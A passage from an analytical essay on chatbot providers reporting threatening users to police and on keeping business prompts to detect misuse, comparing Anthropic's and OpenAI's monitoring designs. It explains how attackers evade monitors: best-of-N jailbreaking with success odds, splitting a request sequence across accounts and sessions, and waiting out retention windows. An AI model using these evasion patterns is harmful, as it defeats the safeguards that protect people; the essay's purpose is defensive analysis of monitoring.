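A false alarm from these measures denies the user an answer rather than sending police to their home, so OpenAI can make the measures much more sensitive. But they can still require more analysis of users. OpenAI wants to apply the stricter limits to anyone it predicts is under 18, even without signs of violent intent, so it has to estimate adults' ages too.

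### The Florida arrest

On 26 September 2026, a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The next day, she allegedly told it that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, and human reviewers reported them to the police, according to the arrest report described in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026). Deputies detained her at home without incident.

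Court records list a charge dated 30 September under a Florida law against written or electronic threats of a mass shooting or terrorism. The charge is a second-degree felony, according to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026). The court appointed a public defender and set her arraignment, the hearing where a defendant answers the charge, for 2 November.

These are allegations, and the account of how the messages reached the police comes from investigators. Anthropic had not commented publicly by early October. The sheriff said the woman had described using AI like a "diary", which might mean she never expected anyone to read the threat. That could matter in court, because the law covers threats made in a way that lets another person view them. Her lawyer could argue that she was writing to a machine, and the prosecution could reply that Anthropic's reviewers read what she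 wrote.

If the report is accurate, the woman named a target, a means and an intention in her messages, so they could have met even OpenAI's old threshold. The case therefore does not test the looser criteria, though it does show that a company can get a warning to the police within days. It also does not show that Anthropic prevented a shooting, because an arrest followed by no attack would be expected whether she was dangerous or venting.

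Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to give personal data to the police when it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to people or property. Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026), quoting the technology site Tom's Hardware, notes that the company's report on government requests uses a narrower standard for emergencies, "danger of death or serious physical injury to a person". A threat to burn down an empty building could therefore qualify under the privacy policy but not the emergency standard.

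The Florida woman's chat was at least the third to reach the police since August, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*. In one earlier case, a Florida man allegedly described to ChatGPT a detailed plan to murder his former girlfriend. OpenAI's report to the FBI led to his arrest, according to OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of incidents. The entry says the report "plausibly prevented harm", which is reasonable but unproven.

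### False alarms among a billion users

Violent plots, like falls, are so rare that most alarms will be false. In an invented example, a chatbot has a billion weekly users, and 100 of them reveal a real plan to attack someone in a given week. The software flags 90% of these people and one in 10,000 of the others. Human reviewers then report 80% of the flagged plotters and 0.5% of the flagged harmless users to the police.

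| In one week | Planning violence | Harmless | Share planning violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 | 999,999,900 | 1 in 10 million |
| Flagged by software | 90 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,112 |
| Referred to the police | 72 | 500 | 1 in 8 |

Without the reviewers, the company would send the police more than 1,100 names for each real plotter. But the reviewers read the private conversations of 100,000 harmless people every week. At five minutes per case, this would occupy about 210 full-time employees.

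The police would visit about 26,000 harmless people a year. Some would be novelists, some would be teenagers making a bad joke, and others would be ill. Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder may confess unwanted thoughts of hurting a relative because the thoughts horrify them. The arrival of armed officers who expect a killer can be dangerous for a person in a mental health crisis.

As reviewers loosen the threshold for referral, they refer more harmless people for each extra plotter they find. If they referred 90% of the plotters they saw and 2% of the harmless people, they would find nine more plotters a week and send the police to 1,500 more harmless people, or about 167 for each extra plotter. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many of the plotters would have attacked and how often a police visit would have stopped them.

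### What the companies publish

OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to the police between July and September 2026, or about 15 a week. That is far below the 572 a week in the invented example, so OpenAI's software must flag fewer people, its reviewers must dismiss more of them, or there must be fewer plotters to find.

The figure is weak evidence about safety. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no baseline to compare it with. A rise could mean more people are planning violence, the software has improved or the threshold for referral is lower. OpenAI also gave no breakdown of the referrals. It plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to Constantin (2026) in *ChatGPT teen safety*.

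Anthropic's published figures are no more useful here. Its report for the second half of 2025 lists no emergency requests from the police, but it does not count the referrals Anthropic makes on its own initiative.

A useful report from these companies would give the number of people flagged, conversations read by staff, accounts closed and users referred to the police. The companies would also have to ask the police what they found and include the answers. Most people would accept some mistakes if 150 of 200 referrals involved credible threats, but if only five did, the companies would have reason to raise the threshold for referral.

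Even with those figures, nobody would know how many dangerous people the software missed. A company could estimate that number by checking, after each violent attack, whether the attacker had an account and whether the software had flagged it. This would require no extra monitoring of other users. The sample would be small, though, because only a few known attackers have used chatbots in their planning, according to Mother Jones. It also reports that specialists in assessing threats are seeing a growing number of high-risk cases involving chatbots.

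### The case for a duty to report

Companies write their own referral rules, and OpenAI's changes show how much the wording affects which chats are reported. A legal duty would set one public threshold for every company. It would also stop a company from staying silent to avoid bad publicity or the cost of reviewing cases. Sometimes the company may be the only one that knows about a threat.

CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, argues that restricting who may use chatbots would not settle what a company must do when it detects alarming behaviour by a user of any age. The Tumbler Ridge shooter was 18, so a ban on younger users would not by itself have required OpenAI to do anything in February 2026.

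The law on therapists offers a precedent. In 1969, a student at the University of California told a psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. Two months later he killed her, and nobody had warned her or her family. In 1976, California's highest court ruled that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient is seriously dangerous must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

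In the Tarasoff case, the referral to the police did not protect her. Warning her directly might have worked better, and the same may be true of warning the person a user tells a chatbot he wants to kill. OpenAI's published steps include notifying the police but not the person in danger.

A therapist also has several advantages over an AI company. She has usually met the patient and knows his history, and she can ask what he meant or arrange to see him again the next day. A reviewer at the company has only text, which may come from someone writing a film script. A therapist with 30 patients will also rarely face such a decision, while the company in the invented example faces 100,000 a week.

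Therapists also have a legal duty of confidentiality, and the duty to protect is an exception to it. Courts have generally not given conversations with chatbots comparable protection, so a reporting duty would require companies to disclose conversations that had no such protection in the first place. The exception in therapy is also fairly narrow. In 1999, the Supreme Court of Canada considered when professionals may break confidentiality for public safety, and it looked for a clear, serious and imminent danger to an identifiable person or group. OpenAI's revised criteria do not require the user to have mentioned a target.

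### The case against it

A badly designed duty would encourage companies to report almost everyone. Suppose a missed attack costs a company $100 million in fines and damages, while a mistaken referral costs it $1,000 in staff time. If *p* is the chance that a flagged user is dangerous, the company saves money by referring whenever

*p* × $100,000,000 > $1,000,

which is true whenever *p* is above one in 100,000. In the example of a billion users, one flagged person in 1,112 was dangerous. The cheapest policy would be to skip human review and send all 100,000 names to the police every week. Lawmakers could reduce this incentive by requiring a human review and by penalising careless referrals as well as missed ones.

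A duty to report can also discourage companies from looking for material they would have to report. US law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they know about, but does not require them to search for it. A company under a similar rule for threats could avoid liability by making its classifiers less sensitive. Requiring the company to search would raise a constitutional problem, because courts might treat the company as an agent of the government and its scanning as a search that needs a warrant.

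Another objection is that people may stop confiding in chatbots. Al-Sibai reported in Futurism that many people were furious when OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it might report users to the police. OpenAI cited the "uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions" as a reason not to refer self-harm cases to the police. Someone frightened by his own violent thoughts has the same reason to want privacy, and if he confides in a chatbot, it might persuade him to see a doctor or call a friend.

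Losing those conversations would also weaken detection. In the invented example, the company referred 72 of 100 plotters. If a quarter of the plotters learned to keep quiet or switched to a chatbot that nobody monitors, the company would refer only 54. Free AI models that run on a user's own computer make switching fairly easy.

No study has measured how many chatbot users hold back because of police referrals, but there is some evidence from therapy. *Doing Their Duty* (2014), by the economist Griffin Edwards, compared US states that introduced therapists' duties to warn at different times. It estimated that mandatory duties increased homicides by about 5%, the opposite of what lawmakers wanted. Patients may have stopped talking about violence, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. The estimate assumes that no other change in those states explains the rise, and homicide rates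 have many causes. Still, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published even an estimate of how its referrals affect deaths.

### Lawsuits and proposals

Lawsuits are already pushing companies to report more. In September 2026, British Columbia sued OpenAI for failing to notify the authorities about the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats (Moon, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). The province filed the case in California (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026).

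Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a similar claim, also filed in California, by a woman suing as Jane Doe over a stalker. She alleges that OpenAI deactivated the man's account after flagging it for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons", and that a safety team reviewed it the next day. The account contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and named people he was targeting. She says OpenAI still failed to cut off his access or warn anyone he had named. If she is right, reviewers had the evidence and could identify potential victims, so the failure again lay in the decision rather than a shortage of data.

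Florida's attorney general also announced a subpoena to OpenAI over a gunman's alleged use of ChatGPT before a mass shooting at Florida State University. Each of these actions concerns a warning that a company allegedly failed to give or harm that a chatbot allegedly encouraged. Someone who gets a mistaken police visit may lose much less money and find it harder to sue, so litigation alone will probably lead companies to refer too many users to the police.

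Canadian ministers were disappointed by their first meeting with OpenAI after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and the justice minister threatened legislation unless the company changed quickly, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. Owen and Hayes want Canada to bring chatbots under a revised Online Harms Act. iNFOnews.ca's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026) reports that British Columbia's attorney general asked the federal government in September to amend the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI.

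CIPPIC describes reported talks about a different arrangement, in which Canadian experts would assess flagged conversations and decide whether to involve the police. Experts with no stake in the company might make better decisions, and could apply one standard across companies. But more strangers would read people's chats. The company could limit the intrusion by removing names and sending only cases that its own reviewers found difficult.

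*Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Canada's AI minister asked OpenAI to review every message it had flagged in the past year and decide whether to refer it to the national police. Such a review might find someone the old threshold had missed, but it would also reopen the conversations of many people whom reviewers had already cleared. It is possible only if the company has kept those conversations. Some business customers arrange for AI providers to store nothing after answering, which would rule out such a review.

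## Keeping business customers' prompts to catch dangerous misuse

Banks, hospitals and law firms often want zero data retention, under which an AI provider stores neither their prompts nor its answers once it has replied. Their prompts contain clients' secrets and patients' records, and a provider that holds no copy cannot leak one or be ordered by a court to hand one over. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* notes that a lawsuit between the New York Times and OpenAI compelled OpenAI to produce 20 million users' chats.

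Storing nothing also makes it harder to notice someone who uses a model to break into computers or develop a weapon a little at a time. To stop that person, the provider has to recognise that a series of requests adds up to something dangerous and know which account to block. It doesn't need the names of the patients or clients who appear in everyone else's prompts. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about whether a provider needs its own copy of the prompts.

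### From the 30-day rule to customer storage

Anthropic had been reconsidering its retention policies since at least March, when its staff finished an internal report on how different policies could improve its safeguards. In May, it disclosed a "major project" to change retention for certain future models.

The new rule took effect on 9 June 2026 with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to approved partners. It sold Fable 5 widely, with extra safeguards, particularly for biology and computer security. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for 30 days on every platform that offers these models, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. The rule changed nothing for people with consumer accounts, because Anthropic already kept their chats. But it overrode earlier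 zero-retention agreements with businesses, as Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* pointed out. Those businesses could keep zero retention only by staying on older models.

Anthropic's reason was that some attacks, such as state espionage and data extortion, become visible only across many requests. In an August risk report, it predicted that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" and could hurt its business if competitors did not follow, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*.

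Regulated companies objected to Anthropic keeping their prompts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a company that lets another firm hold its data may have to notify all its customers and change their contracts. Rules also restrict who may read privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, and a reviewer at Anthropic would not be allowed to. Many of these customers already monitored their own staff and accepted the case for monitoring AI, so much of the disagreement was about who would hold and read the data.

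On 19 August, OpenAI promised in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that zero retention would continue, and previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to find patterns across requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. The Wall Street Journal saw this as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

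About two weeks later, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which stores the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable with zero retention. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, attributed the change to pushback from businesses. The headline slightly overstates the change, because 30-day retention remains the default. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies that default to the newest versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and offers the temporary zero-retention exception only for Fable in a company's internal applications.

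By December 2026, both replacements existed, but neither was a default:

- OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing to business customers in phases on 22 September, according to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by an AI consultancy.
- Anthropic opened a public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in late November. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported the change on 23 November. It works on Anthropic's own platform and through Amazon and Google, while support for Microsoft's Foundry was still to come, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*.

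Neither system is for consumers, so people who type private worries into an ordinary ChatGPT or Claude account have less protection from the provider than a business customer such as a bank does.

### How a pattern can hide in separate requests

Suppose a school lets pupils use a chatbot for homework. The chatbot may help with one paragraph of the exam essay but must not write all four. A pupil asks for one paragraph at a time and uses a friend's account for half of them.

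| Day | Account | Request | Request checked alone | Paragraphs seen on that account | Paragraphs seen on both accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pupil's | Opening | Allowed | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Friend's | Second paragraph | Allowed | 1 | 2 |
| 8 | Pupil's | Third paragraph | Allowed | 2 | 3 |
| 20 | Friend's | Conclusion | Allowed | 2 | 4, so the rule is broken |

A filter that checks each request without storing it finds nothing wrong. A monitor that stores each account's requests but reviews accounts separately finds at most two paragraphs. Only a monitor that stores requests for at least 19 days and can link the two accounts catches the pupil.

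OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave reporters a more realistic example. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Security professionals commonly ask each of these questions.

Weak evidence of this kind can add up quickly. Suppose one user in a million is an attacker, and an attacker is twice as likely as anyone else to ask each suspicious question. One such question raises the odds that a user is an attacker to only two in a million. Twenty questions multiply the original odds by about 1.05 million, which makes the user slightly more likely than not to be an attacker.

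That calculation treats the 20 questions as independent, but they are not. A professional hired by a company to test its defences would also ask most of them. Evidence of misuse therefore builds up more slowly than the calculation suggests, and the monitor needs context to tell a tester from a malicious user.

Some patterns of misuse can be detected without keeping any text. Anthropic mentions "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. If a filter stops 99% of them and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 300 has about a 95% chance of getting at least one through. A provider could prevent this by storing only a count of each account's blocked requests and suspending the account after ten.

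Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, made a similar point in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). A system cannot detect behaviour over time unless it remembers something, so the companies' real disagreement is over how much original text they need in addition to the signals they derive from it. One clear advantage of keeping the text is that investigators who discover a new method of attack can search the past month's prompts for it, whereas counts or labels chosen in advance may not cover it.

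### Clio, an earlier way to study chats in bulk

Anthropic had already tried to learn from many conversations without having people read them. In December 2024, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described its method in *Clio*.

1. Claude reads each conversation and writes a short summary, with instructions to leave out anything that identifies the user.
2. Software groups similar summaries into clusters, such as "help with a job application".
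3. Claude gives each cluster a title and description, again without private details. The system drops clusters that contain too few users or conversations.
4. Claude checks what remains for private information and arranges the clusters into broader topics, which analysts can browse.

To test Clio's accuracy, the researchers ran it on 19,476 invented chats whose topics they already knew. It recovered the right categories about 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. To test privacy, they had an AI model grade the material at each stage, and it found almost no identifying details in the final clusters. Both results are encouraging, but invented chats are probably tidier than real ones, and an AI grader may overlook the same clues as the AI that wrote the summaries. An attacker might also open enough accounts for a cluster about one real person to meet the minimum size.

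Clio revealed a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Acting on such a finding requires knowing which accounts are involved, so Anthropic let a small number of authorised staff trace safety results back to accounts.

Clio suits large patterns better than rare ones, because the minimum cluster size that protects a person with an unusual illness also hides a lone attacker with an unusual plan. Clio reduces how much people read, but someone still has to keep the chats until it runs.

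Anthropic later used Clio to research which jobs people do with AI. In 2025, Google researchers published Urania, a similar system with differential privacy. Differential privacy gives users a mathematical guarantee that Clio lacks but, as with the noisy fall detector, it prevents the system from reliably flagging a single conversation.

### Who holds the prompts and the keys

The 2026 designs keep the text and let software read it. They differ mainly in where they keep the text and who learns what the software found.

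| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing with zero retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | With Anthropic or the cloud company | In the customer's cloud account | In the customer's cloud account |
| What the system stores | All prompts and answers | A "rolling window" of traffic | Flagged or sampled prompts and answers |
| Who controls the encryption keys | The provider, or the customer on request if eligible | The customer, if it chooses to | The customer, if it chooses to |
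| What an alert contains | Flagged text, available to reviewers | A case file without prompts or answers | For OpenAI, only its category and severity |
| Who can read flagged text | A few approved Anthropic reviewers | The customer's staff | The customer's staff |
| What the customer can check | Logs of staff access, if eligible | Its own storage and access logs | Its own storage and the full alerts |

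"Zero retention" now means only that the provider retains no exchanges. Convective explains that OpenAI's software encrypts any exchange it flags or samples and writes it to the customer's storage for 30 days. The customer is not allowed to delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index of the records, but when customer-managed keys are switched on, it cannot decrypt the records with its own key alone.

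Storing a sample reveals less than storing everything, but it could make patterns harder to detect. Suppose an attack consists of three requests that each look harmless, and the system stores one in ten harmless-looking requests at random. It would store all three in only one in a thousand such attacks. OpenAI could avoid much of this problem by setting the first filter to flag even slightly suspicious requests, but the system would then store more innocent ones.

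Anthropic's system analyses a window of traffic for signs of cyberattacks, biological weapons work and stolen passwords. For customers that use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the cloud company runs the monitoring. When the system finds something, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which the customer's security team can fetch and investigate. According to Pogorelec, neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud company's can review the conversations.

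A customer has to select these protections. Anthropic lists the customer's own storage, the customer's own keys and fully automated review as three separate options. Anthropic charges nothing for them, but the customer pays its cloud company for storing and reading the data.

OpenAI's promise has several exceptions. It keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, for staff to review and report as the law requires. In its developer documentation, OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from individual customers for specific models, after written notice. Under "Private Retention", it then stores encrypted prompts on its own computers, and no person reads them unless the law requires it. Under "Safety Retention", which OpenAI may impose to investigate or prevent severe risks, staff may read text that its software has flagged.

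That last exception is defensible because it limits human reading to customers the company has a reason to investigate. It also means that a hospital cannot assume zero retention is permanent when it decides what to put in a prompt.

Moving the data to the customer protects people more from the AI company than from the customer itself. Under Anthropic's system, a bank holds its employees' prompts to Claude, along with alerts about suspicious behaviour. Its security team needs these to find a stolen password, but a manager could also use them to see who asks for help with simple tasks or writes to Claude about a difficult boss. Employers could already log prompts, but these systems give more of them a reason to. Electronic logs in lorries were put to secondary uses, and the same could easily happen here.

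It also shifts the work of investigating alarms to the customer. If a bank's 50,000 employees each send 20 prompts a day and the software wrongly flags one prompt in 100,000, the bank's security team would have ten false alarms a day to investigate. A large bank can handle that, but a small clinic may have nobody to do it.

### Gaps in the two designs

Misuse that spans several accounts is harder to detect when every customer keeps its own data. If a thief steals passwords from two companies and uses each company's account for half of an attack, the evidence is split between two storage accounts with separate keys. Anthropic's and OpenAI's announcements describe patterns that span accounts, but do not explain whether their software can compare one customer's traffic with another's. The provider could keep a small central record of warning signs from every customer, but this would restore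 some of the exposure that customer storage was meant to prevent. The encrypted protocols used for outside inspections might in principle let the provider compare traffic across customers, but the prototypes handled far simpler rules.

The customer may also be responsible for the misuse. A company that buys Claude as a front for hackers has a reason to ignore a Safety Case. OpenAI receives the category and severity of each alert, so it can block such a customer without reading anything. In its September announcement, Anthropic says the flags go "directly to the customer" but doesn't say what happens if the customer does nothing. This gap is less serious because Anthropic limits the arrangement to eligible organisations and still applies its real-time filters and enforcement systems to customers that have temporary zero retention.

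The companies also haven't explained publicly how an innocent customer could challenge a mistake without revealing its data. OpenAI lets customers appeal by sharing the relevant text, but a law firm that must keep a client's documents confidential would have to either reveal them or give up the appeal.

A bank can check who opened its storage and when, but it cannot easily check what the provider's software did with the text after reading it, or whether the software sent out only a category and a severity. Gogia thinks the design is feasible and that verification is the hard part. One of the outside groups that worked on Anthropic's system says its members helped define "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look". This suggests that such conditions exist, but the announcement does not list them.

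### Chat services that the provider cannot read

Some services go further and try to keep the provider from reading a chat even while the model is answering it. In an end-to-end encrypted messenger, only the two people talking hold the keys, and the company passes on text it cannot read. A chatbot cannot work in quite the same way, because the model has to process the words and runs on a company's computers.

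Apple, Google and Meta therefore use what *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* calls private AI clouds. The user's device encrypts the prompt so that only a sealed area of a processor can decrypt it. Before sending the prompt, the device requests a signed fingerprint of the software the processor is running, a step called remote attestation. If the fingerprint does not match an approved program, the device does not send the prompt. When the answer is ready, the sealed area encrypts it and erases the text.

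This is weaker than end-to-end encryption. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out that users still have to trust the hardware maker, outside network operators and the systems that monitor for abuse. Attestation proves only which program is running, so someone has to inspect that program to know that it does not copy prompts. Apple publishes its server software so that outside researchers can do this.

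Much misuse detection is still possible inside the sealed area. The model can refuse a dangerous request, and a filter can check each prompt and answer before the area erases them. To help the filter find patterns over weeks, the device could also send the user's earlier conversations with each new prompt, but an attacker would delete that history. The sealed area could instead keep its own encrypted notes on each account and release a warning only when the notes reach a threshold.

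Linking accounts is much harder because the sealed area would need a shared memory covering many users. A flaw in the hardware could then expose all of them at once. Outside the sealed area, the provider still has account details, payment records, network addresses, and the number and timing of requests. These could reveal someone who sends 300 variations of a prompt in an hour, but not someone who asks one innocent-looking question a week.

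The greatest loss is that no employee can read a flagged chat, such as a novelist's murder scene, and dismiss a false alarm. The provider has to act on the filter's result or ask the user to hand over the chat. Blocking one answer because of a flag alone may be acceptable, but reporting someone to the police would be much harder to justify, and the police would have little to investigate.

Publishing the software creates another difficulty, because attackers can study the filter and practise against it. But keeping the filter secret would prevent users from checking what it looks for. Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues in the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that such technology can improve both safety and privacy. Tetali also lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems.

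### Whether keeping prompts catches more misuse

Anthropic called retention "essential" for detecting attacks that span many requests. Its reasoning is sound but incomplete, because how much retention helps depends on how many attackers spread their work across requests, how often the software recognises the pattern and how easily attackers can adapt.

The public evidence does not answer those questions. Pogorelec cites an Anthropic report from September about an operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen passwords between sessions. The case shows that real attacks can extend over several sessions, but not that a filter that checks each request separately would have missed this one, or that 30 days of stored prompts exposed it.

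Neither company's announcement includes a detection rate, with or without retention, or a false alarm rate. The central safety claim is therefore untested in public, as is OpenAI's claim that its system can find the patterns while protecting customers' privacy.

The choice of 30 days needs evidence too. If the gap between the first and last revealing requests in an attack averages five days and follows an exponential distribution, with short gaps more common than long ones, a seven-day window would contain about 75% of such attacks and a 30-day window almost all of them. If the average gap were one day, seven days would contain 99.9%, and keeping prompts for another 23 days would leave them exposed for longer while capturing almost no more attacks. An attacker who knows the limit can also wait 31 days between steps, though forcing attackers to work that slowly would itself be useful.

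Anthropic's change of plan weakens the case for the original rule. If Enterprise Frontier Safeguards detects misuse as well as the company expects, Anthropic never needed to hold these customers' prompts itself, and the June rule would have had trouble meeting the GDPR's necessity test. If the new system detects less, Anthropic has given up some safety to keep its customers. The temporary exception also raises the question of whether storing prompts was necessary, because it let some companies use Fable for months with no stored prompts. Anthropic may have judged those companies unlikely to misuse it, but it has not published figures to support that.

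Comparing the misuse found among customers with and without retention would not settle whether retention helps catch misuse. Companies eligible for the exception are probably more careful than average, and nobody can later search deleted prompts for attacks that the filters missed.

Planted attacks would make a much better test. A company could have its own testers carry out 200 harmless imitations of attacks, each spread over several sessions and accounts. It could then run three detectors on the same traffic, one that checks single requests, one that checks seven days of requests and one that checks 30 days. If the single-request detector caught 40% of the attacks and the 30-day detector caught 60%, the margin of error on the difference would be about ten percentage points at most. The company could also run the detectors on ordinary traffic to count how many innocent customers each one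 flags.

Anthropic already has some of the tools. In October, it announced an automated system for attacking its own biological weapons filters. The system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons and took one or two days instead of weeks or months. The company also aims to automate investigations of attacks across many users by January 2027, starting with cyberattacks on some of its products. An outside evaluator could run the planted attacks and publish only the rates, which would reveal no customer's prompts and little that would help an attacker.
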